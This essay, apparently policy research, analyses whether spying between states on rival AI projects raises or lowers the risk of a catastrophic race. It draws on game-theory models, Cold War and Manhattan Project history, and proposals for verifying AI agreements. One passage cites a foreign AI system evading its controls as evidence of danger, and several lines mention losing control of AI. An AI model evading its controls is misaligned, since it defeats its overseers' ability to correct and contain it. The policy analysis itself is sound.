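The leader settles on a safety level of Δ/e, or on full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as e. Taking more care than this would let the follower overtake it, and taking less would add risk without any benefit.

With an enmity of 0.6, a lead of 0.3 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.17 and the chance of disaster rises to 83 per cent. A theft that helped the follower catch up would have this effect, and so would an accurate report that the follower was closer than the leader had thought.

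### When ignorance is safer

Now suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and that neither team knows even its own. If both teams start at safety level s and one lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the better chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and in those cases its AI would now be riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance when s = µ/(2e). If µ and e are both 0.6, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

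If each team knows its own capability and its rival's, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The average gap between the two teams is a third of µ, or 0.2. The leader's average safety is therefore 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

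That conclusion is too broad for a government deciding whether to spy. Armstrong and colleagues defend the case of total ignorance on the grounds that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. That was reasonable in 2013, but a government with a frontier laboratory on its territory now has a fair idea of what its own side can do, so it starts from a middle case in which each team knows only its own capability. A team of capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), at least when µ is below 1 + e. The more capable team wins, with an average capability of 0.4, so its average safety is 0.4/1.6 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Learning the rival's capability as well reduces that chance to 67 per cent.

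The table below applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams with an enmity of 0.6. The range µ is how much capability can vary relative to the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Range of capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 88% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 50% | 42% |
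| 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |

Learning about the rival reduces the average risk until µ, the range of capability, reaches about 1.62, and increases it after that. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes very unlikely as the range widens. If teams also know their rival's capability, even two strong teams take big risks when they are closely matched, and close matches remain fairly likely. At the maximum enmity of 1, knowing both capabilities is never safer than knowing only one's own.

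Individual cases vary widely around these averages. For example, in the race where µ is 0.6, a team with the highest possible capability, also 0.6, chooses a safety level of 0.375 if it knows only its own capability. If it learns that its rival is at 0.1, it can raise that level to 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 63 to 17 per cent. If it learns that its rival is at 0.55, it lowers the level to 0.08, and the chance of disaster rises to 92 per cent.

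Knowledge matters less when there are more competitors. With five teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent if the teams know nothing, 85 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 83 per cent if each knows every team's capability. Several companies now compete at the frontier, so learning about one rival may do less good or harm than in the two-team examples.

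### When luck decides part of the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead assume that a higher score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on a number, m, which they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 99 per cent when m is 50.

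They proved that states are always at least as safe knowing nothing as knowing only their own capabilities. Whether learning each other's capabilities makes them safer depends on m. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, shared knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and riskier above it. Two close rivals can see that cutting corners isn't worth the risk when luck matters a lot, because it gains them so little. When luck hardly matters, both know that being slightly faster can win the race.

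Even then, shared knowledge need not add much risk. As m grows without limit, the race becomes perfectly decisive and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Their formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent at these settings, with or without shared knowledge. Shared knowledge makes such a race much more dangerous only if capability varies more widely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew what a faster programme would gain. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, learning a rival's position is safest early on and most dangerous near the end, which is also when governments will most want to know it. It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is now.

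The paper's main model includes only the risk from the winner's technology. In a version where the loser's tests can also cause disasters, states take fewer precautions, because each bears the whole burden of its own precautions while others share the benefit. That version seems closer to AI, since companies that come second still release their models.

### Spying that the other side does not notice

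Neither model includes a spy. Emery-Xu and colleagues liken shared knowledge to a world where espionage has made secrets impossible to keep, and they leave the decision to spy for later work. But a successful clandestine operation informs only one side. The other side doesn't know it has been spied on, so it has no reason to change its behaviour.

This case can be worked out from the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues. With µ and e again at 0.6, an unsuspecting team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.25, which gives it a score of 0.15. A spying team with a capability of 0.6 learns that it can be more careful and still win, so it raises its safety from 0.375 to 0.45. A spying team with a capability of 0.3 would have lost without the information. Now it can win with a safety level just under 0.15, which raises the chance of disaster from 75 to 85 per cent. A team with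 a capability of 0.2 would have to lower its safety so far to win that it prefers to let the other team win.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, secret spying by one side reduces the chance of disaster from 75 to about 73 per cent. When µ is 2, it raises the chance from 21.3 to 21.5 per cent, whereas knowledge on both sides raises it to 27 per cent. In this model, undetected spying by one side makes little difference to the risk, and most of the added risk in the wider race comes from both sides knowing that they are close. That gives a government a reason to keep its findings secret. If it publishes an assessment that the rival has nearly caught up, perhaps to win a larger budget, the rival learns this too.

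### What governments do when they cannot see

A frightened government that lacks information about its rival may assume the worst, rather than judge the rival's position by sensible odds as the case for ignorance assumes. If the team with a capability of 0.6 believes that its rival is at 0.55, it cuts its safety to 0.08 even if the rival is really at 0.1. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s, when it built up its long-range missiles in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

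*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. It adds that officials may tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if they think they would otherwise fall behind. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes how one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. A government without good information may respond by hedging more itself.

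Ignorance of a rival's progress also deprives a leader of the chance to be careful, because a laboratory that doesn't know it is a year ahead can't count on having that year for testing. This matters even more if making a system safe takes time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states whose chance of a safe system is close to zero if they deploy immediately and approaches certainty as they spend longer on safety research. A leader in that position needs to know the size of its lead to judge how long it can wait before deploying.

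A government that learns it is behind may not react as calmly as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a game resembling an AI race, in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Players who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. That fits the models if the followers are close, but it casts some doubt on the prediction that a distant follower will give up. The experiment is weak evidence about states, because players in a laboratory game risk much less than a government does.

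### Learning whether a rival has slowed down

Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has slowed down. The latter became more important in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing frontier development to let safety research catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two competitors would slow down out of self-interest. They model companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

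Each company chooses a speed of development from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the most advanced model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid this risk by both advancing at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

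A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Suppose the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to outweigh the gains from racing, and pacing will fail however open the companies are. If λ is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last even when companies hide their progress for a long time. Between these two values, pacing can last only if each company finds out quickly enough when the other speeds up.

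A company that cheats can use the delay to build a lead. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and a company can hide its progress for a year, it can gain half a year's worth of full-speed development before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. A spy could also shorten it, without the company's consent, but wouldn't deter a company that doesn't know about the spy from cheating.

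However, faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a company that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each company also fears that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If they trust each other somewhat, they may both stop at an agreed time. But if each can soon find out whether the other has stopped, it is tempted to keep going until it has proof, and if both do this, neither stops.

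In one numerical example, each company sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational enough to stop. If the unit of time is a year, and news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the companies may both stop at once, though they may also race on for ever. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster strikes. A company does better to stop first and count on its rival to follow only if news takes less than about seven months. The example assumes a very high risk of disaster, so the exact figures mean little. But it shows that moderately good intelligence about a pause can be worse than poor intelligence, because it encourages each side to wait for the other.

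### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a state that learns it is losing can only go faster or give up. A real government could also sabotage its rival's data centres, threaten war, cut off its rival's chip supply or offer a deal. The first two could be as dangerous as a careless race, so the figures above may understate the harm done when a state learns it is behind. They may also understate the benefits of knowing a rival's progress, because states can hardly strike a fair bargain if they disagree about who is ahead. *The IAEA Solution* models one such bargain, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

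Enmity is also fixed in the models, though spying could change it. Suppose a leader with an advantage of 0.3 catches a foreign agent in its laboratory, and enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The chance of disaster then rises from 50 to 67 per cent, even if the agent took nothing. This example may overstate the effect of being caught, since most governments already assume their rivals spy on them. Finding an agent in an unexpectedly sensitive post would probably raise enmity more than finding one they had always suspected.

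Enmity depends partly on what each side thinks the winner will gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common assumption that the first state to build an AI as capable as people in all areas would gain a decisive advantage over the others. If both sides came to reject that assumption and enmity fell from 0.6 to 0.3, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 could maintain complete safety. Finding out that a rival does not plan to use its AI for conquest could also reduce enmity.

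A large gap may even be dangerous when rivals are deeply hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race over time in which states can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same researchers found that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. News that a rival is far ahead might then alarm a government into taking desperate risks.

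### Which facts are safer to know

A government is generally safer knowing that a rival is far behind. It can then give its laboratories time to test their models, and it has less reason to fear a surprise. A government that knows it is far behind is also less likely to take risks, unless it is desperate. Rough information, such as public estimates of computing capacity, is often enough to show that the gap is large.

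Evidence that two rivals are nearly level is the most dangerous to share, especially late in a race. It is likely to come from internal test results for unreleased models, which are also the most useful information a spy inside a laboratory can provide. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states that must either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, or pause. It assumes, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It finds that when the states are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control would be extremely harmful.

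Roussel and colleagues also found that states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. A stolen document showing that a rival's new method works could therefore speed up a race even if nobody copied the method. The government's own researchers would learn from it that the problem has a solution, and roughly where to look. Proof that a particular method works is probably the kind of information about a rival that is most often safer left unknown.

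Knowledge of a rival's safety failures has nearly the opposite effect. In the same model, pausing is the better choice for both states if losing control would be harmful enough, and a record of a foreign AI system evading its controls is good evidence of that danger. A minister might still wrongly conclude that the country must win because its rival is so careless. But a government that doesn't know about the failure cannot warn anyone or check whether its own AI systems have the same fault.

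Nobody can choose to learn only the reassuring facts. An intelligence service that steals test results to find out whether a rival is far behind may find that the two are level. The service can still decide what to ask and who will hear the answer. It can tell ministers how large the gap is without telling the country's own laboratories, whose engineers would be the ones cutting corners. Ministers can also decide in advance how they would respond to each possible answer. If they would tell the laboratories to hurry whether the rival was ahead, level or behind, they cannot justify the spying as a way to make the race safer.

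## Spying as reassurance and as a check on agreements

A government might also spy in the hope of avoiding a race. Officials who can see that a rival isn't building what they fear have less reason to build it themselves. If they can check whether the rival keeps its promises, it is safer for them to make promises in return. Some spying may therefore benefit its target as well as the spying state.

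### The functional argument

In *Tolerance of International Espionage* (2003), Christopher Baker asks why states punish spies at home but have never agreed to ban spying abroad. He draws on functionalism, a theory of international relations that developed after the Second World War. Functionalists think that governments serve their citizens best by cooperating on practical matters, as France and Germany did when they pooled their coal and steel, and that the habit of cooperating leads to peace. Baker argues that governments tolerate espionage because it makes such cooperation possible between states that don't trust each other.

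Before talks begin, a government may refuse to negotiate because it suspects its rival of bad faith, and information about what the rival really wants can persuade it to try. Once there is a draft agreement, each side needs a way to tell whether the other is cheating. It can rely on assurances, meaning what the other side chooses to show it, and on verification, meaning what it finds out for itself. Baker thinks the usual forms of both fall short. Inspectors often give notice, so a cheat can prepare for them, and India hid its preparations for a nuclear test in the late 1990s because it knew when satellites would pass overhead. Spies can look without giving notice. If their findings match the other side's declarations, the government has some reason to believe the next declaration.

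Baker adds that a country's own legislators may object to admitting foreign inspectors, which forces negotiators to settle for weak inspections. The government may still sign the agreement if it expects its spies to detect what the inspections miss.

Spying can reduce how much a state needs to trust its partner before signing an agreement. Suppose the state gains 1 if its partner complies but loses 10 if the partner cheats undetected. With no way of checking, the state should sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Now suppose its spies would catch a cheat four times out of five, early enough to limit the loss to 1. The expected loss from a cheating partner falls to 2.8, so the state can sign even if it puts the chance of cheating as high as 26 per cent. A partner that expects to be spied on also has less to gain from cheating.

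One of Baker's few examples is awkward for his argument. In October 2002, eight years after North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme, the world learned that it had a second, secret programme. Baker suggests that effective espionage could have exposed this programme years earlier, when diplomacy might still have worked. But North Korea reportedly admitted to it after an American envoy confronted its officials with intelligence about uranium enrichment, and the agreement collapsed within months. Earlier detection might have led to a better outcome, but detecting a violation is not enough to save an agreement.

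### What the Alsos mission changed

The history of the atomic bomb offers a test of whether reassuring intelligence slows a race. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, when his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not rely on that conclusion, because failing to see a German bomb programme did not prove there wasn't one.

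The Alsos mission was a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed Allied troops across Europe. At Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit later wrote that this was eight months before the first American test.

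The discovery changed very little. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls that he no longer had a reason to be at Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Other scientists who had joined because they feared Germany stayed, most often telling him that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. The previous March, Groves had said at a dinner with Rotblat that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

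Good news about a rival can stop a programme only if fear of that rival keeps it going. A company that builds frontier AI for profit or to cure diseases won't stop when a spy reports that Chinese developers are behind. Alsos also shows how much access reassurance may require. Indirect evidence never fully persuaded Groves, who remained unconvinced until the Allies had captured the German scientists and their papers. A peacetime intelligence service can't occupy a rival's laboratory to get that kind of access.

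American intelligence did not repeat its success against Germany when it turned to the Soviet Union. Houghton notes in a dissertation on the two efforts that the Soviets tested an atomic bomb almost four years sooner than American experts had expected.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the American intelligence agencies' joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

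| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 by 1960 |
| Late 1957 | US Air Force | 500 by 1960 |
| 1960 | US Army and Navy | 50 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | US Air Force | 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| September 1961 | Air Force dissent | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

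The Soviet Union had deployed two missiles by the end of 1960. According to the Arms Control Association, analysts had mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and readers compared this with how many the United States planned to build. The Air Force also had an institutional interest in high estimates. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and he told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

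Satellites exposed the Soviet bluff about missiles. American crews recovered the first film from a CORONA reconnaissance satellite in August 1960. A year later, US intelligence agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and many suspected sites turned out to hold none. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, later wrote that the agencies' 1961 estimate had found four Soviet missiles, but the document gives 10 to 25 launchers.

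Spying may not give a government the reassurance it wants. The new information dispelled one threat but confirmed another. In the same estimate, the agencies judged that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

Better knowledge removed the fear of an overwhelming Soviet lead, but it did not stop the American build-up. The United States had about 40 operational intercontinental missiles in 1961, by Ellsberg's count, and 1,054 by 1972. Better American knowledge did not reassure the Soviet Union either. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration publicly described American superiority, and many historians count this exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. A government that wants its spying to calm a race should consider how the rival will react once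 the rival's weakness is public.

### Treaties that protect satellites

Satellites did more for arms control a decade later. On 26 May 1972 the two countries signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972), which roughly froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. In both, each side promised to use its national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors) to check compliance, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to deliberately conceal things from them. Neither side had to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that already had a roof could keep it.

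These promises required each side to accept being watched. A state that blinded a satellite, or put up new covers to hide its missile launchers, would now be breaking a treaty. The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise doubts about compliance, including interference that might have been unintended. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting such sensors, which later arms treaties followed.

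The sensors also influenced what the two sides could agree to limit. The Interim Agreement limits launchers on land and on submarines rather than the missiles. On land it covers only fixed launchers. The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused and the agreement left them out.

The 1972 clauses only partly support Baker's argument. He defines espionage as deceitful collection of information by people, which excludes satellites, and none of the treaties allows a state to bug an office or recruit an official. The international lawyer Steven Ratner, according to Michigan Law, counts checks on treaties as spying that international law explicitly allows. The disagreement is partly over the definition of espionage. Both superpowers accepted observation that each could carry out on the other from a distance, without deceiving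 or endangering anybody. The Soviet Union had earlier regarded aerial reconnaissance as espionage, so states can agree to accept a practice they once condemned.

### When spying misleads or gives offence

Iraq is the best-known case of intelligence agencies reporting weapons that did not exist. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informants' reports to the United Nations Security Council. His claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose account to German intelligence was false. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded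 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

False alarms can destroy the benefit Baker describes. In the earlier calculation, suppose the spies also wrongly accuse one honest partner in five, and each false accusation leads to a conflict the state values at −5. An honest partner is then worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the state should not sign however much it trusts the other side. An intelligence service that makes mistakes can still help an agreement work, but only if governments respond to its reports by investigating further.

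Accurate spying can also ruin talks. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union, two weeks before the leaders of both states were due to meet in Paris. Khrushchev demanded an apology, President Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed. The flight gave Khrushchev a very good reason to walk out, though he may have had others. The American Secretary of State, whom Baker quotes, said that the government would have failed in its duty if it had not tried to reduce the danger of surprise attack. His defence had some merit, since earlier U-2 flights had helped to show that American fears of a Soviet lead in bombers were false.

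### What outsiders can see of an AI project

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile base, because it needs a great deal of power and its cooling equipment is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites.

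Company documents, permits and sales records add to what satellites show. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI identified sites housing only 15 per cent of them, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence service could presumably find more.

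Overhead imagery cannot show which algorithms are running in a data centre, or how capable or safe a model is. Power readings can sometimes show whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but not what the model can do or whether anyone has tested it properly. A better training method may make a model more capable without any new buildings. In 1961 American analysts could learn most of what they needed by counting launchers, but even a complete count of the chips in a rival's data centres would not show what its engineers can do with them.

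The Bulletin's article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a state can fake AI advances fairly easily and that rivals may then spend heavily trying to match them. Satellites cannot expose that kind of bluff, but internal test results might. The most reassuring evidence about a rival's AI is therefore often available only to an insider or an intruder.

### What AI proposals ask of intelligence services

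Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states' ability to reach an agreement on AI may depend on whether they can verify it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for verifying such agreements. Six include satellite surveillance and four include human intelligence or interviews, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence. Most proposals focus more on controlling chips at known sites than on finding hidden ones.

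*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. Three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Intelligence services are available now and can work without the other side's cooperation, whereas states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers improve them.

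The paper calls the effectiveness of intelligence work "unclear". The main strength of intelligence work is that large groups find it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a state that wanted to cheat could use a small, closely watched team, and AI systems may take over much of the work that now requires people. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, though it would still learn only what those two governments chose to tell it.

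The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that opposes building superintelligence for now, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, members' intelligence services would supplement the work of a joint technical body, and its wording on national technical means comes from the ABM Treaty. But satellites are a much weaker check on AI than on missile launchers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six methods, because a state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread training over many small sites.

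States would probably keep spying even if they had secure monitoring devices on their chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how their agencies might watch rival AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest a secret project, penetrate other intelligence services, and investigate companies that might be fronts. Constant surveillance of researchers would cover thousands of people who had broken no rule, for as long as the agreement lasted. It could also spread the kind of suspicion that has already made many scientists of Chinese descent feel unsafe in American universities.

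The search for hidden sites will get harder if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail. A site with 1,000 chips would draw about one megawatt and could pass for an ordinary building. Satellites would be less useful for finding it, so intelligence services would rely more on human sources, but the site would also employ fewer people they could recruit.

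### Showing secret evidence

Suppose an engineer tells a foreign intelligence service that her company is secretly training a model larger than an agreement allows. If the foreign government publishes her evidence, it may expose her and lose any later warnings. If it keeps the evidence secret, her own government can deny the violation, and other countries have to decide which government to believe without seeing the evidence. Secrecy also harms a state that is falsely accused, because it cannot rebut evidence it hasn't seen.

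A state can show its evidence more easily when the target already knows how it was collected. In October 1962 the United States displayed photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba to the Security Council. The world had known about the U-2 since 1960, so the photographs revealed little about American spying methods. Christopher Baker writes that an informant in the Soviet military had supplied drawings of similar sites that helped the Americans identify them, but the photographs could persuade other governments on their own.

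Evidence about a rival's AI development would often consist of text and numbers, which are easy to forge. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. American officials had held copies for months. A government that used a stolen table of test results to accuse a company would have trouble proving the table was real.

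An intelligence service can avoid much of this difficulty by telling inspectors where to look. The inspectors can then gather their own evidence and show it to everyone, including the accused. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and satellite images and documents from member states helped it investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections, known as challenge inspections. But inspectors would have to act quickly, because a company can delete a model in minutes, whereas uranium can leave traces for years.

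### Whether inspection could replace spying

Inspection is easier to justify morally than spying because the inspected state has agreed to it. It doesn't require deceiving engineers or putting them in danger, and the accused state can respond to the findings. Inspectors can also examine what satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often make up for verification technology that does not yet exist. Inspection can also be designed to protect secrets that a spy inside a company's network could expose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe.

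Staff could report violations without becoming foreign agents. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could meet inspectors regularly and in person, report anonymously on a narrow list of questions, and be rewarded for doing so. An engineer who used such a programme would have her own government's permission to speak, although a cheating government might still try to silence her.

However, inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, which would solve part of this problem. If that worked, states would have to search for hidden chips only when an agreement began. Until such tracking exists, an agreement that relied on inspection alone would leave an obvious way to cheat.

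Intelligence services can also ruin inspections by using them as cover. United Nations inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and soon afterwards American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used their operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had already been obstructing the inspectors, but the reports supported its complaint that they were spies. The inspectors stayed away for almost four years, during which American agencies had to rely more on defectors. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no banned stockpiles or revived nuclear programme, and their findings proved more accurate than the intelligence agencies' assessments.

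Once a rival has agreed to effective inspections, a government can hardly justify spying to learn what its inspectors could find out. It may still need to know whether the rival is hiding other projects. That requires knowing roughly how many chips there are and where they are, but it does not require the model's weights or the company's code. Before any agreement, the government has no inspectors to send, and spying may be the only way to find out whether its fears about the rival are justified.

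## Who gains and who loses when technology is stolen

Spying that helps two governments keep an agreement may benefit its target, and theft between rivals may sometimes benefit both. A company that wins customers with stolen technology usually takes them from someone else, but copying an idea doesn't stop its owner from using it. If two rivals each know something the other doesn't, both may do better once each uses both ideas.

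Whitney and Gaisford (1999), in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, studied spying between countries whose firms compete. They found that the spying country typically gains, even though the target will often respond with counter-espionage. The spying country's firms have lower costs, and they may also gain strategically because rival firms then have reason to produce less. When two producing countries spy on each other, both may be better off because the spying spreads technology. Consumers generally benefit as well.

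### How two thieves can both gain

Suppose one company in country A and one in country B sell the same product to the rest of the world. The price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit would cost 49 to make, but each company has found a different way to cut that cost by 9. A company that knows both methods can combine them.

Each company picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. That output is

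(100 − 2 × its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost) / 3,

and its profit is the square of that number. If each company uses only its own method, both have a unit cost of 40. Each makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 400. A company that also steals its rival's method has a unit cost of 31. The last column of the table gives the buyers' gain, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

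| Who steals | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Only A | 57 | 676 | 289 | 924.5 |
| Both | 54 | 529 | 529 | 1,058 |

If only A steals, it gains 276 and B loses 111. If both steal, each earns 129 more than if neither did. Buyers pay less in either case. Each side does better by stealing whatever the other does, so the two don't need to trust each other to reach the outcome that benefits everyone, in which both steal.

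The result depends on the two companies having found different methods. If both had found the same one, neither would have anything to steal. If only A had found a method, B's theft would raise B's profit from 196 to 400 and cut A's from 529 to 400. Buyers would still gain, but A would have no reason to welcome the arrangement.

Consumers do not always benefit either. In *Spying in Multi-market Oligopolies*, Billand, Bravard and colleagues model firms that compete in two connected markets, where doing more in one raises the cost of serving the other. Spying improves the firms' products, but in some cases it leaves both consumers and society worse off. Firms would sometimes choose not to spy even if it were free.

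### What theft does to research

So far the example has left out the cost of developing the two inventions. Before either company has found anything, each has a unit cost of 49 and earns 289. If one finds a method and keeps it secret, its profit rises to 529, a gain of 240. If its rival steals the method at once, each earns 400 and the inventor gains only 111. A company that expects theft will therefore drop research that costs between 111 and 240.

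Companies still do research that costs less than 111, so theft spreads the results without reducing invention. Theft causes problems when research costs more. Suppose it costs each company 150.

| What the companies do | Price | Each company's profit after paying for research |
|---|---|---|
| Both do research and keep it secret | 60 | 250 |
| Both do research and steal from each other | 54 | 379 |
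| Neither does research | 66 | 289 |

Everyone would be best off if both companies did the research and each used the other's results as well as its own. But once theft is easy, a company can earn 400 instead of 379 by skipping the research and stealing its rival's results. Both companies reason this way, so neither does any research.

The companies earn more when their technology is stolen than when they keep it secret, because they no longer spend heavily just to avoid falling behind each other. Buyers pay 66 instead of 60, and their gain falls from 800 to 578, a loss larger than the companies' savings. If the companies could agree to share both the research and its results, each would earn 379 and buyers would pay 54. Spying can't produce that outcome because it gives neither company a reason to pay for its share of the research.

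Whether theft helps or harms a group of competitors therefore depends largely on how much research it discourages. Theory can't settle that, and the best evidence comes from a country that stole technology on a very large scale.

### East Germany's informants

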